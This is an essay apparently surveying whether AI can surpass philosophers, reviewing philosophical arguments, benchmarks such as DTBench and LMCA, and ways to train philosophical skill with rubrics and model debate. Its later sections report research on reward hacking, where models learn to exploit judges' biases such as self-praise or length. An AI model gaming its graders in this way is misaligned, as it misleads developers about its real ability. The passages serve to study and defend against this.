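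Williamson also rejects the most obvious substitute, rewarding a model for agreeing with people. Experimental philosophers survey the public about cases like the stopped clock, and he objects that these surveys measure what people think rather than what is true. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019) he adds that even a verdict that all humans share could be wrong, because an innate bias might produce it.

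But Williamson's account also gives a reason to expect philosophical skill to transfer from other fields. If judging the stopped clock takes only ordinary judgement, then a model that has learned to assess hypothetical situations in law, medicine and engineering has already learned much of what it needs. The experiments on transfer from mathematics had mixed results and didn't test philosophy. Researchers could test Williamson's view more directly by training a model on several sciences and measuring how much it improves in philosophy and in a science it hasn't practised, such as linguistics. Similar gains in both would support Williamson, while a large gain in linguistics and none in philosophy would support Wei Dai. Researchers would still need a fair way to grade the philosophy.

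Some parts of philosophy don't need any transfer, because other sciences already study the same questions. Sunday-Grève and Williamson discuss several overlaps, including those between philosophy of language and the study of meaning in linguistics, between philosophy of physics and the most theoretical parts of physics, and between the theory of knowledge and probability theory. A machine that surpassed linguists on a question both fields study would have surpassed philosophers on it too. Machines could then surpass philosophers in one area at a time, with ethics probably among the later areas, since no natural science answers its central questions.

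Machines may also become good at part of model-building. Williamson distinguishes knowing how a model behaves mathematically from knowing roughly how it corresponds to the real thing. A machine could work out every consequence of the lottery in seconds, and Lean could check its proofs. It takes judgement to decide whether human belief is enough like the lottery for those consequences to matter. Still, Williamson suspects that model-building has plenty of easy discoveries left, because philosophers have hardly tried it and have no training in it. A machine that excels at mathematics might make many of them early.

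A weakness of the argument from small contributions is that a thousand copies of an AI are useful only if somebody can tell which of them have found something. When about 950 of Anthropic's agents searched for new enzymes, biologists could test a promising candidate in the laboratory. If 950 agents each wrote an argument about personal identity, people would have to read the arguments to judge them, because no laboratory could test them.

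A commenter on the post also objects that geometers can define a point and move on, whereas philosophers have to keep examining their concepts while they use them. The post's author replies that all sciences rely on words and concepts, and that philosophy may differ only in degree. This reply defends Williamson reasonably well, but it is less reassuring to a developer, because a large enough difference in degree could still delay philosophy by years.

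### A by-product of general intelligence

Bentham's Bulldog is also optimistic about machines doing philosophy, but his case doesn't rely on philosophy being a science. He gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, though he doesn't predict when. He is more confident that AIs can become better philosophers than people are, and says it would be surprising if anything made that impossible. A machine could surpass human philosophers without finding the right answers, because even the best of them don't have the right answers to most moral questions, or at least can't agree on them.

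His main argument concerns how people became able to do philosophy. He points out that people know many things they can't check directly, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. They also seem to know some philosophy. For example, most philosophers now reject logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Rejecting logical positivism didn't help anyone leave more descendants, so he argues that philosophical ability came with the general ability to reason, which natural selection did favour. Machines might also acquire philosophical ability as a by-product, and developers, unlike evolution, can aim for it directly.

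This is good evidence that a mind can learn some philosophy without answer keys, but weaker evidence about how much it will learn. Philosophers, whose ability is a by-product of evolution, are still divided over Newcomb's problem, and a machine whose ability arose in a similar way might be quicker without being any better at settling such disputes. The comparison also works less well for ethics, because natural selection may have favoured moral feelings directly. Companies can train machines specifically for philosophy, but they have put far more effort into programming.

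Bentham's Bulldog has doubts of his own, including that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent. Someone who starts out certain that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter could reason without mistakes and end up with a consistent but terrible moral theory. Similarly, greater intelligence may not correct a machine's wrong initial intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog hopes, but doesn't claim to know, that the training that makes machines accurate elsewhere will also give them good intuitions, perhaps without human failings such as our inability to picture very large numbers of victims.

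He also considers whether only a conscious being can answer some philosophical questions. Something that has never felt pain might be unable to see what is bad about it. He replies that models learn human judgements from human writing, and that current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad. That reply works well for torture, which people have written a great deal about, but less well for new kinds of mind. His other reply is that if consciousness is necessary, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But people would then need to know which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions they most want help with.

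Two further reasons for optimism apply once AI is very capable. Philosophers rarely need experiments, so competent machines could advance the subject quickly. People could also devote some of an enormous supply of AI labour to inventing better ways of getting machines to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that there may be no such way, or that finding one may require the philosophical ability that the machines lack. The agents that Chen and colleagues used could invent training methods because each method received a score within about half an hour. Agents looking for a way to train machines in philosophy would first have to work out what to score. Even if they succeeded, philosophy would be automated after AI research, because the plan depends on automated researchers.

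### Being able and being inclined

Joe Carlsmith thinks machines will probably become capable of good philosophy by default, and that the bigger problem is whether they will use that ability as people would want. His essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) describes philosophy largely as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and so as a response to distribution shift. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and the company did not review it.

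The process he has in mind goes back and forth between cases and principles. Someone may believe both that causing needless suffering is wrong and that eating meat is fine. When she notices the tension, she may give up meat, restrict the principle or decide that the suffering isn't needless. Once her judgements and principles fit together, she has reached what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium". A reader of the essay warns that this method is disputed, so a developer who built it into a machine would be taking a side in that dispute.

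Carlsmith calls his subject "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. Aliens might arrive at the same mathematics as people without sharing our way of deciding whether to use pigs in medical experiments. A machine would then have to learn a particular human practice, which people themselves don't understand very well.

On capability, he argues that a machine better than people at everything is, by definition, better at philosophy. It could work out how thoughtful people would extend their ethics to a new case, even if it had no inclination to follow them. For example, a model might correctly describe what careful people would conclude about the pigs and then, when running a laboratory, apply whichever meaning of "humane" its training happened to reward.

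Carlsmith thinks getting a capable model to do good philosophy is much like getting it to do other conceptual research, but possibly harder, because nobody in ethics gets the feedback available in some other fields. Forecasters can practise on short-term predictions and soon find out whether they were right, and a company can test its safety arguments on less dangerous systems.

Carlsmith's argument can't settle the order because, under the definition it uses, it would hold even if philosophy were the last thing machines learned. He says only that the capability will probably come "eventually", and he notes that getting it sooner might take special data and a lot of tedious work. Wei Dai replied in the comments that AIs may not learn all the important parts of human philosophy in the time that matters, even if they appear competent. He added that copying philosophers is risky because they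 disagree so much that many of them must be wrong.

The distinction between ability and inclination makes a lag harder to recognise. If a model gives a shallow answer about personal identity, it may be unable to do better, or training may have taught it to give the short, agreeable answers people prefer. Better training could bring out philosophical skill that a model already has, and philosophy might then catch up suddenly, but the same training would only teach a model without that skill to sound more thorough.

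### Clearing up confusions

Williamson and Wei Dai both expect philosophers to produce theories and answers. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that they should instead clarify language, because many philosophical problems come from misunderstanding how words work. If he was right, language models may already be almost as good as the best human philosophers. People use them every day to find ambiguities and clarify confusing sentences, and companies keep improving these skills because customers pay for them.

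In an old puzzle, a ship's owner replaces every plank, and the question is whether it is still the same ship. A model can explain that it is if "same" means "having a continuous history", but not if it means "made of the same material". Some people would then feel that nothing is left to explain, while others would still want to know which sense matters when the question is about a person.

Williamson argues that this kind of clarification is less modest than it looks. In his discussion with Sunday-Grève, he says that proposed clarifications usually turn out to be shaky arguments based on dogmatic assumptions about meaning. People who disagree about a philosophical question often understand each other well. He told Filosofisk supplement that clarifiers often say someone must mean either A or B when there are other possibilities. A language model can make the same mistake in clear prose, and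 checking whether it has left out a possibility may take as much philosophy as answering the original question.

Wittgenstein's view gives developers an easy source of feedback, since they could ask users whether they still feel confused. But a model rewarded for ending confusion might learn to make people stop asking questions without helping them understand. Some questions also seem to remain after any amount of clarification. A model could distinguish five meanings of "suffer" for a farmer who worries that insects might suffer, and he would still have to decide whether to spray his field.

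Williamson and Wittgenstein can't both be right about what philosophy is, but an optimist needs only one of them to be right, provided that the rest of the argument from that philosopher's view works.

### Possible, or soon enough?

The table shows separately what each argument implies about whether machines can surpass philosophers and about when. "In time" here means at about the same time as machines surpass people in the sciences that need no laboratory.

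| Argument | Can machines do it? | Will they do it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy shares its methods with science | Probably, if they can do all the other sciences | Only if shared methods mean that the same training works |
| Philosophy shares questions with other sciences | Yes, for those questions | Yes, for those questions |
| Evolution produced philosophers without selecting for them | Probably, to at least a human standard | Gives no date |
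| Philosophy needs no experiments | Doesn't establish ability | Speeds up progress only after machines are competent |
| AI labour could devise better methods | Possibly | No, since the AI labour has to come first |
| Very advanced AIs will be capable by default | Yes, if they are better than people at everything | Gives no date |
| Philosophy is the clarification of language | Yes, if that is all it is | Yes, perhaps ahead of some sciences |

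The case that machines can surpass philosophers is therefore fairly strong, but much weaker as a case that they will do so in time to keep pace with science. For philosophy as a whole, this second claim depends mostly on skills transferring from other fields, which researchers have barely tested, or on Wittgenstein's view, which leaves out many of the questions people most want to answer.

If Bentham's Bulldog is right about how fast machines would work, a delay in automating philosophy could be less serious. Suppose machines become competent at philosophy five years after science, and then do philosophy a hundred times as fast as people. They would get through five years of human philosophical work in less than three weeks. That would be soon enough for any question that could wait, but too late for irreversible decisions that people had made during those five years.

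## How well AI systems do philosophy now

If philosophy is going to lag years behind science, current models should already show signs of it. Researchers have tested whether models can imitate a philosopher, whether people think their answers are good, whether their opinions are consistent and, on a few topics, whether their answers are correct. A model could do very well on the first three kinds of test even if its answers were wrong.

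### Imitating Daniel Dennett

In the early 2020s Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones, and asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had expected 80 per cent, and readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well.

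This result was impressive because GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, but it measured only how well the model imitated Dennett, whether or not Dennett was right. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) adds in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that on one question the model arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett did himself. By this measure, a philosopher who says something new in an interview does a poor job of imitating himself, even though saying new things is a large part of a philosopher's work.

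Clay and Ontiveros would like a tool that imitates philosophers, answering questions such as what the moral philosopher Philippa Foot would say about an argument. They think it would help philosophers even if it understood nothing.

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared AI models' opinions on scientific realism with those of physicists and philosophers. Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is, including things nobody can see. The models imitated the human spread of views, but they leaned slightly less towards realism and their views were significantly more coherent.

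### Answers rated blind

Meng, Ye and colleagues came closer to testing quality in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025). Every year from 2023 to 2025, philosophy students and scholars in China wrote questions they thought would best separate people from machines. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and OpenAI's then-current model answered all of them. The students and scholars then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

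| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six qualities that the group rated, including argumentative rigour (4.4 against 3.9) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews, though, the same people said that a machine could not be original. One had challenged a model's argument about free will and found that the model only repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory. The ratings and the interviews could both be accurate, since a model may write a good short answer and then defend it badly.

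The study was too small to show that machines had overtaken professors. It began with 16 raters, many of them students, and lost four. Each year's human average came from only eleven answers. The participants received 40 yuan a year, less than $6, so the professors may not have tried very hard. Short answers to set questions are also a small part of a philosopher's work.

The ratings may not have been blind either. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that about 90 per cent of people could tell which text came from an AI, and that their beliefs about AI affected their ratings. People who thought machines can't reason overrated the logic of human texts, while people who thought machines can reason were harder on human arguments. Raters who believed machines incapable of philosophy would probably have marked GPT-4.5 down if they recognised its style,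 so this bias could also have hidden part of its lead.

The public also seems to like AI moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. These ratings, including the one for correctness, measure only how the advice seemed to readers. If the model told a woman to reveal a family secret and the columnist told her to keep it, readers might prefer the model's letter because it was kinder and better organised, even if its advice was wrong.

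### Decisions that someone has predicted

Some philosophical questions have answer keys. Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled the boxes a person chooses from, gives its name to a family of decision problems. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines them as cases in which a person's choice is correlated with the outcome other than through its direct physical effects. Voting may be a realistic example, because a large electorate probably contains people who think much like the voter and will decide as she does.

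The two main theories of choice in cases like Newcomb's problem are evidential and causal decision theory. On the evidential theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news, so they should take one box. On the causal theory, they should consider only what the act causes, so they should take both. *A comprehensive list of decision theories* (Oesterheld, 2017) traces the disagreement to 1969 and lists many alternatives.

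Philosophers haven't settled which theory is right, but they often agree on what each theory recommends. If the predictor is right exactly half the time, for instance, one box is worth $500,000 on average and both are worth $501,000, so the two theories agree that people should take both. In 2024 Oesterheld and four colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, which PromptLayer's *Can AI Truly Grasp Decision-Making?* (2024) summarises. The dataset's successor, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether a person should take one box. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40 per cent on the questions with correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent.

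This is the nearest thing in philosophy to a mathematics score, and models have very little room left to improve on it. But it tests whether a model can work out what follows from a theory, the part of decision theory most like mathematics, so a model could answer all 407 questions correctly without being able to judge which theory to accept.

A model's attitudes may also depend on accidents of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, a model plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other copy does, but copies tend to make the same choice, so a pair that follows evidential decision theory will cooperate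 and score higher than a pair that defects.

Reinforcement learning can favour defection in a twin prisoner's dilemma. If half the model's attempts cooperate, a cooperating attempt averages 1.5 points and a defecting one averages 3. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* explains that training that compares each attempt with the group's average therefore strengthens defection and the causal reasoning that led to it. After such training, Kimi favoured causal decision theory more without having found a better argument for it, so a model's opinion about Newcomb's problem is poor evidence of philosophical insight.

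### Judging arguments

Most philosophical questions have no answer key, but experts may agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short statements of a position, with arguments against each one. They gave each argument an overall score and also rated how central its target was to the position, how strong the attack was, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was and how much of it was irrelevant. For example, an objection to utilitarianism about infinite amounts of happiness may be hard to answer, but it deserves a low rating if the defender has said she is considering only finite cases.

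One position in the dataset is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish what people ought to do:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critic objects that the second premise, which says that all her beliefs are true, including those about what people ought to do, is already a claim about what people ought to do. All three experts rated this objection at 1. Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's mistake as typical of the models they tested, which often reached a wrong conclusion without thinking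 very much.

The dataset, called LMCA, has since grown. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with DTBench and with ACCoRD, a test of whether a model's opinions contradict one another.

| Test | Material | Meaning of a score of 100 | Estimated ceiling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | Perfect match with the experts' ratings | 85 | 60 per cent |
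| ACCoRD | 567 checked consistency rules | No inconsistency | 100 | 20 per cent |
| DTBench | 407 questions with correct answers | Every answer correct | About 100 | 20 per cent |

The weighted ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, with 73.6. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about August 2027. The figures do not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The team built the index in collaboration with Anthropic, whose model has the highest score, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat the work.

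According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so being consistently harsher than the experts doesn't lower a model's score. The ceiling is 85 because the experts disagree with one another. To estimate this ceiling, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours.

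This score measures agreement with particular people. Emery Cooper, one of the project's researchers, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and for many of them hers is the only rating. The experts agree with one another much more than they do with models, which suggests they are judging something real. But colleagues who work together and discuss their disagreements may also share mistakes. A model could also gain points by recognising style, because in the 2025 version the models' arguments were mostly weak and the researchers' long arguments were nearly always strong.

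The score also could not show that a model had surpassed the experts. If a model noticed a real flaw that Cooper had missed, it would lose points for disagreeing with her. The researchers can correct her rating if someone points out the flaw, and she did recheck her biggest disagreements with the strongest models. But rechecking corrects a rating only when the model's reasons are good enough to convince her.

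Consistency tests don't have this problem, because they don't need an expert's opinion. For example, a model should never give a higher probability to "insects feel pain and farmers should stop spraying them" than to "insects feel pain". If it does, at least one of the probabilities must be wrong. The weakness of these tests is that consistency is very easy to achieve. A model that answered "50 per cent" to every question would obey this rule, and its probabilities for a claim and its opposite would add up to 100 per cent.

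A slightly more demanding rule is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to fish being conscious. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to angling being wrong if they are, and 10 per cent if they are not. By the law of total probability, it should then assign 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, to angling being wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on this law and found that the most coherent was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. On questions with known answers, persistent incoherence was also a sign that a model's answer was false. That is some reason to distrust an incoherent model in ethics as well, though a coherent one could still be wrong.

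Most tests of moral reasoning only compare a model's verdicts with people's. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) instead asked twelve leading models to lay out the steps of an argument. A test like this can catch a model that reaches a popular verdict for bad reasons. But a model could do well by accurately reconstructing other people's arguments without ever inventing one.

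### What philosophers report

Philosophers who use AI in their research have seen it do things that these tests don't cover. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has been developing the "saturation view" in population ethics, which holds that variety is valuable in itself and that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. According to the summary of a February 2026 interview with podcast host Wiblin, MacAskill says ChatGPT Pro has helped him enormously with formal philosophy, letting him work out mathematical parts of the theory that were beyond his training.

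MacAskill's account is good evidence that a model can speed up a professional's work, though it is self-reported. It also fits the suspicion that machines will master the formal parts of philosophy first, since the model contributed mathematics to a philosophical idea that came from people. Bentham's Bulldog ranked models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates, but he was judging philosophical answers in general. MacAskill could agree with that ranking and still find the models extremely useful.

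In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman complains that many of his fellow philosophers treat philosophy as a growing collection of truths, so that it no longer matters who found them or how. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature and expresses the outlook and voice of a particular person. He also doubts that software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation if it can't feel or care about anything, and asks why philosophers with two dozen colleagues down the hall would rather talk to Claude.

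If he is right, even a machine that produced flawless arguments would not surpass philosophers, because the arguments would not express anyone's experience of the world. His evidence that philosophy never settles anything is weaker. He says functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, was a "dead letter" until AI revived it. Several philosophers replied that it had never died, and one recalled that it was the most popular view of the mind in the survey of philosophers.

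In one reply, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero accepts that philosophy may never accumulate truths, but says it does produce other results, such as knowledge of which objections a theory faces and which versions of it fail. Philosophers get these results by testing variations of a theory against every known objection. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations. This forecast is plausible for much of analytic philosophy, but somebody still has to decide whether each objection works, and LMCA suggests that models are not yet as good at that as experts are.

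### AI authors and AI referees

Philosophers also disagree about whether journals should print what machines write. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue in *Publishing Robots* that if an AI writes an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They imagine a man who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They think most people would want the journal to print it, because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy, however it came about. Their argument doesn't depend on whether any AI can write such a paper yet.

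To keep journals from being overwhelmed by submissions, Eva and colleagues would require at least one person to sponsor each AI paper, check its citations and vouch for it. Journals might also limit each philosopher to one such paper a year. Eva and colleagues expect AI to be especially good at noticing when philosophers are talking past each other and at surveying literatures too large for anyone to read.

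Kaufman would probably object that Bob's paper at least came from Bob. Another philosopher who responded to Kaufman argues that, even if philosophy does aim at truths, it may be valuable for philosophers to grasp something by working it out themselves, and this could outweigh the time that AI saves. That is a good reason for philosophers to keep writing papers, but less clearly a reason for a journal to withhold a good argument from its readers.

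Eva and colleagues do not want AI referees to review AI papers without people, because the subject could drift away from anything people care about. Evidence from another field suggests a second reason for caution. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, each with at least two human and two AI reviews, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 80 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score about 75 per cent of the time. Combining all the reviews gave the highest figure, 88 per cent.

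The difference is modest, and it doesn't prove the human reviewers were better judges, because the people who accepted or rejected the papers had read the reviews first. Results from a machine-learning conference also don't show whether AI referees would do worse in philosophy, where they can't rerun an experiment, or better, because they can read everything relevant to a paper.

### A fair comparison with mathematics

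The best benchmark scores in philosophy and mathematics are similar, but the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent on DTBench, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath. These FrontierMath problems are research-level mathematics, whereas DTBench tests whether a model can work out what follows from theories that philosophers already have. Machines have also proved theorems that no mathematician could prove. No machine has produced a comparable result in philosophy, and if one did, philosophers might not agree that it had.

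The Conceptual Reasoning Index is even harder to compare with mathematics, because most of the score comes from rating other people's arguments, while the famous results in mathematics came from producing new ones. A score of 73.6 out of a possible 91 also doesn't mean that a model is four-fifths as good as a philosopher. These numbers therefore can't show whether philosophy is behind, or by how much. The tests do suggest that models are improving steadily at judging arguments and are already excellent at the most formal questions.

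For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give both fields the same task and judge it the same way. They could ask leading models and leading philosophers for full-length papers on questions that nobody has written about, have an editor remove differences of style, and ask specialists which paper in each pair is better without telling them who wrote it. Mathematicians would do the same with papers in their own field. If specialists preferred the machine's paper 60 per cent of the time, about a hundred independent judgements would be enough to distinguish this from an even split. At a day each, the judgements would take less than half a year of one person's work in total.

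The mathematicians' judgements would also help to interpret the philosophers'. Researchers could check the mathematical proofs in Lean and see how often the mathematicians had preferred a paper with a false theorem because it was well written. If this happened often, there would be little reason to trust a machine's win in philosophy, where nobody could run that check. The philosophers could at least judge the same papers again five years later, after their colleagues had looked for mistakes.

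## Training philosophical ability without an answer key

A hundred careful judgements by specialists might be enough to test a model, but reinforcement learning can use more than a million graded answers. Developers who want to train a model in philosophy therefore need a much cheaper way to grade its work than having a philosopher read each paper. Most proposals use another AI model as the grader, but they differ in how they try to stop its mistakes from spoiling the training.

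### Marking with a rubric

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should include or avoid, like the marking scheme for an exam. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and turned it into 7 to 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The small model then wrote sixteen answers, and a judge model marked them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and the reward was

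reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, avoiding a pitfall 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3. An ordinary answer key is a rubric with one criterion.

Here is an invented rubric for an essay on the surgeon and the healthy visitor, with the marks for one essay.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
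| Distinguishes killing from letting die | 1.0 | Yes |
| Answers the objection that five deaths are worse than one | 1.0 | No |
| Tests its explanation on a second case | 0.7 | No |
| Names a philosopher who has discussed the case | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids misdescribing the opposing view | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.2 / 3.9, or about 0.56. None of the criteria depends on whether the surgeon may kill the visitor, so philosophers who disagree about that could still agree on the mark.

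Rubrics worked well in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues got the best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten. A model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on a test of medical advice than one whose judge had no rubric. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general ones, such as "the answer is concise".

The reference answers also helped. In a further comparison on the medical test, a model trained without a rubric scored 23.9 per cent. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised this to 32.0, and rubrics based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore didn't need a reference answer, which is encouraging for philosophy. But a model writing a medical rubric unaided can draw on a lot of settled medical knowledge. It has much less settled knowledge to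 draw on when the question is whether merging two copies of a conscious program would be wrong.

A rubric can reward the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that take off marks for spurious steps, which a check of the final answer would miss. Such rubrics could help because models trained on answer keys may explain correct answers poorly.

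### Learning to please the judge

The main danger is that the model learns what the judge rewards instead of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a panel of three leading models. Each time the training judge started to give the model credit for another criterion, they checked whether the panel agreed. With a weak judge in medicine, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger judge, all three rejected 15 to 21 per cent, and the figure did not rise during training.

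The judges often gave full credit to answers that made only one of two required points, or that implied something they should have stated. A judge of philosophy could easily make the same mistake by crediting an essay with answering an objection that it only mentions.

A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about one point in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. This is probably because about 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but very hard to list every way it could go wrong. A philosophy model trained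 like this might learn to mention every known objection without answering any of them well.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge so that a small model earned a bonus when its answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. Before training, it scored 42.8 on health questions. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

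The model tended to learn a bias sooner if the irrelevant feature was already common in good answers. This is a bad sign for philosophy, where good arguments are often written in clear and confident prose. If a judge favored confident prose for its own sake, a model would probably learn this bias early.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model can't optimise for a fixed list of criteria. It also compares the training judge's marks with those of a stronger judge every 20 steps. If one set of marks rises while the other falls, the model has probably begun to exploit the training judge. Philosophers could act as the stronger judge, since they would need to mark only a small sample. But if they and the training judge gave high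 marks to the same bad arguments, both sets of marks would rise and the comparison wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Debate between models

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different way to help a weak judge, in which two models argue against each other and the judge decides who wins. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the debaters' evidence in the original experiments helped a judge with limited abilities classify images.

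A judge may be able to follow a dispute it couldn't settle alone, because it doesn't have to explore every possible argument. A debate can go billions of ways, but the judge hears only one. If both debaters are skilled and want to win, each will choose the strongest reply available, so the debate the judge hears is evidence of how the others would have gone.

A judge can't read the forty-thousand-page theory of lying, for instance, but a critic that has read it might point out that page 9,214 contradicts page 31. The judge then needs to read only those two pages to check the objection. If a skilled critic can find only trivial errors, that is some evidence that the theory is sound.

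This works only if the critic can narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. A debate about the surgeon might end with one side insisting that killing the visitor is obviously wrong and the other denying it. That wouldn't help a judge that can't tell which reaction to trust. A dishonest debater might also spread an error across so many steps that its opponent can't show where it is.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Google model on difficult mathematics problems. The model both wrote the solutions and argued against them. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

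| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6 per cent |
| Weak judge with critic | 74.7 per cent |
| Answer key | 77.3 per cent |

The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with a weak judge and training with an answer key. It also kept the model's accuracy near its peak as training went on. Without a critic, accuracy began to fall even though the judge's marks kept rising. That stability would be more valuable in philosophy than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't see when to stop training.

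In early trials, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Many of the solutions were correct, so the researchers could tell that the critic was winning too often. If a critic defeated every moral theory, developers would find it hard to know whether the judge was accepting bad objections or every theory had a serious flaw.

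Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training the debaters. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single objection provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

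With only five pairs, this is just a promising hypothesis. But it fits what philosophers know about counterexamples. A counterexample such as the stopped clock can refute a definition in one short objection, just as a single input can show that a computer program is faulty. Debate may therefore be better at teaching models to avoid bad definitions than to choose between rival moral theories, where the replies to objections seem to matter more.

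People may be better judges of debates than some AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which covers five experiments with 507 people, reports mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance. If people have to do the judging, debate improves each judgement but still requires substantial human labour.

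### A ladder of evaluators

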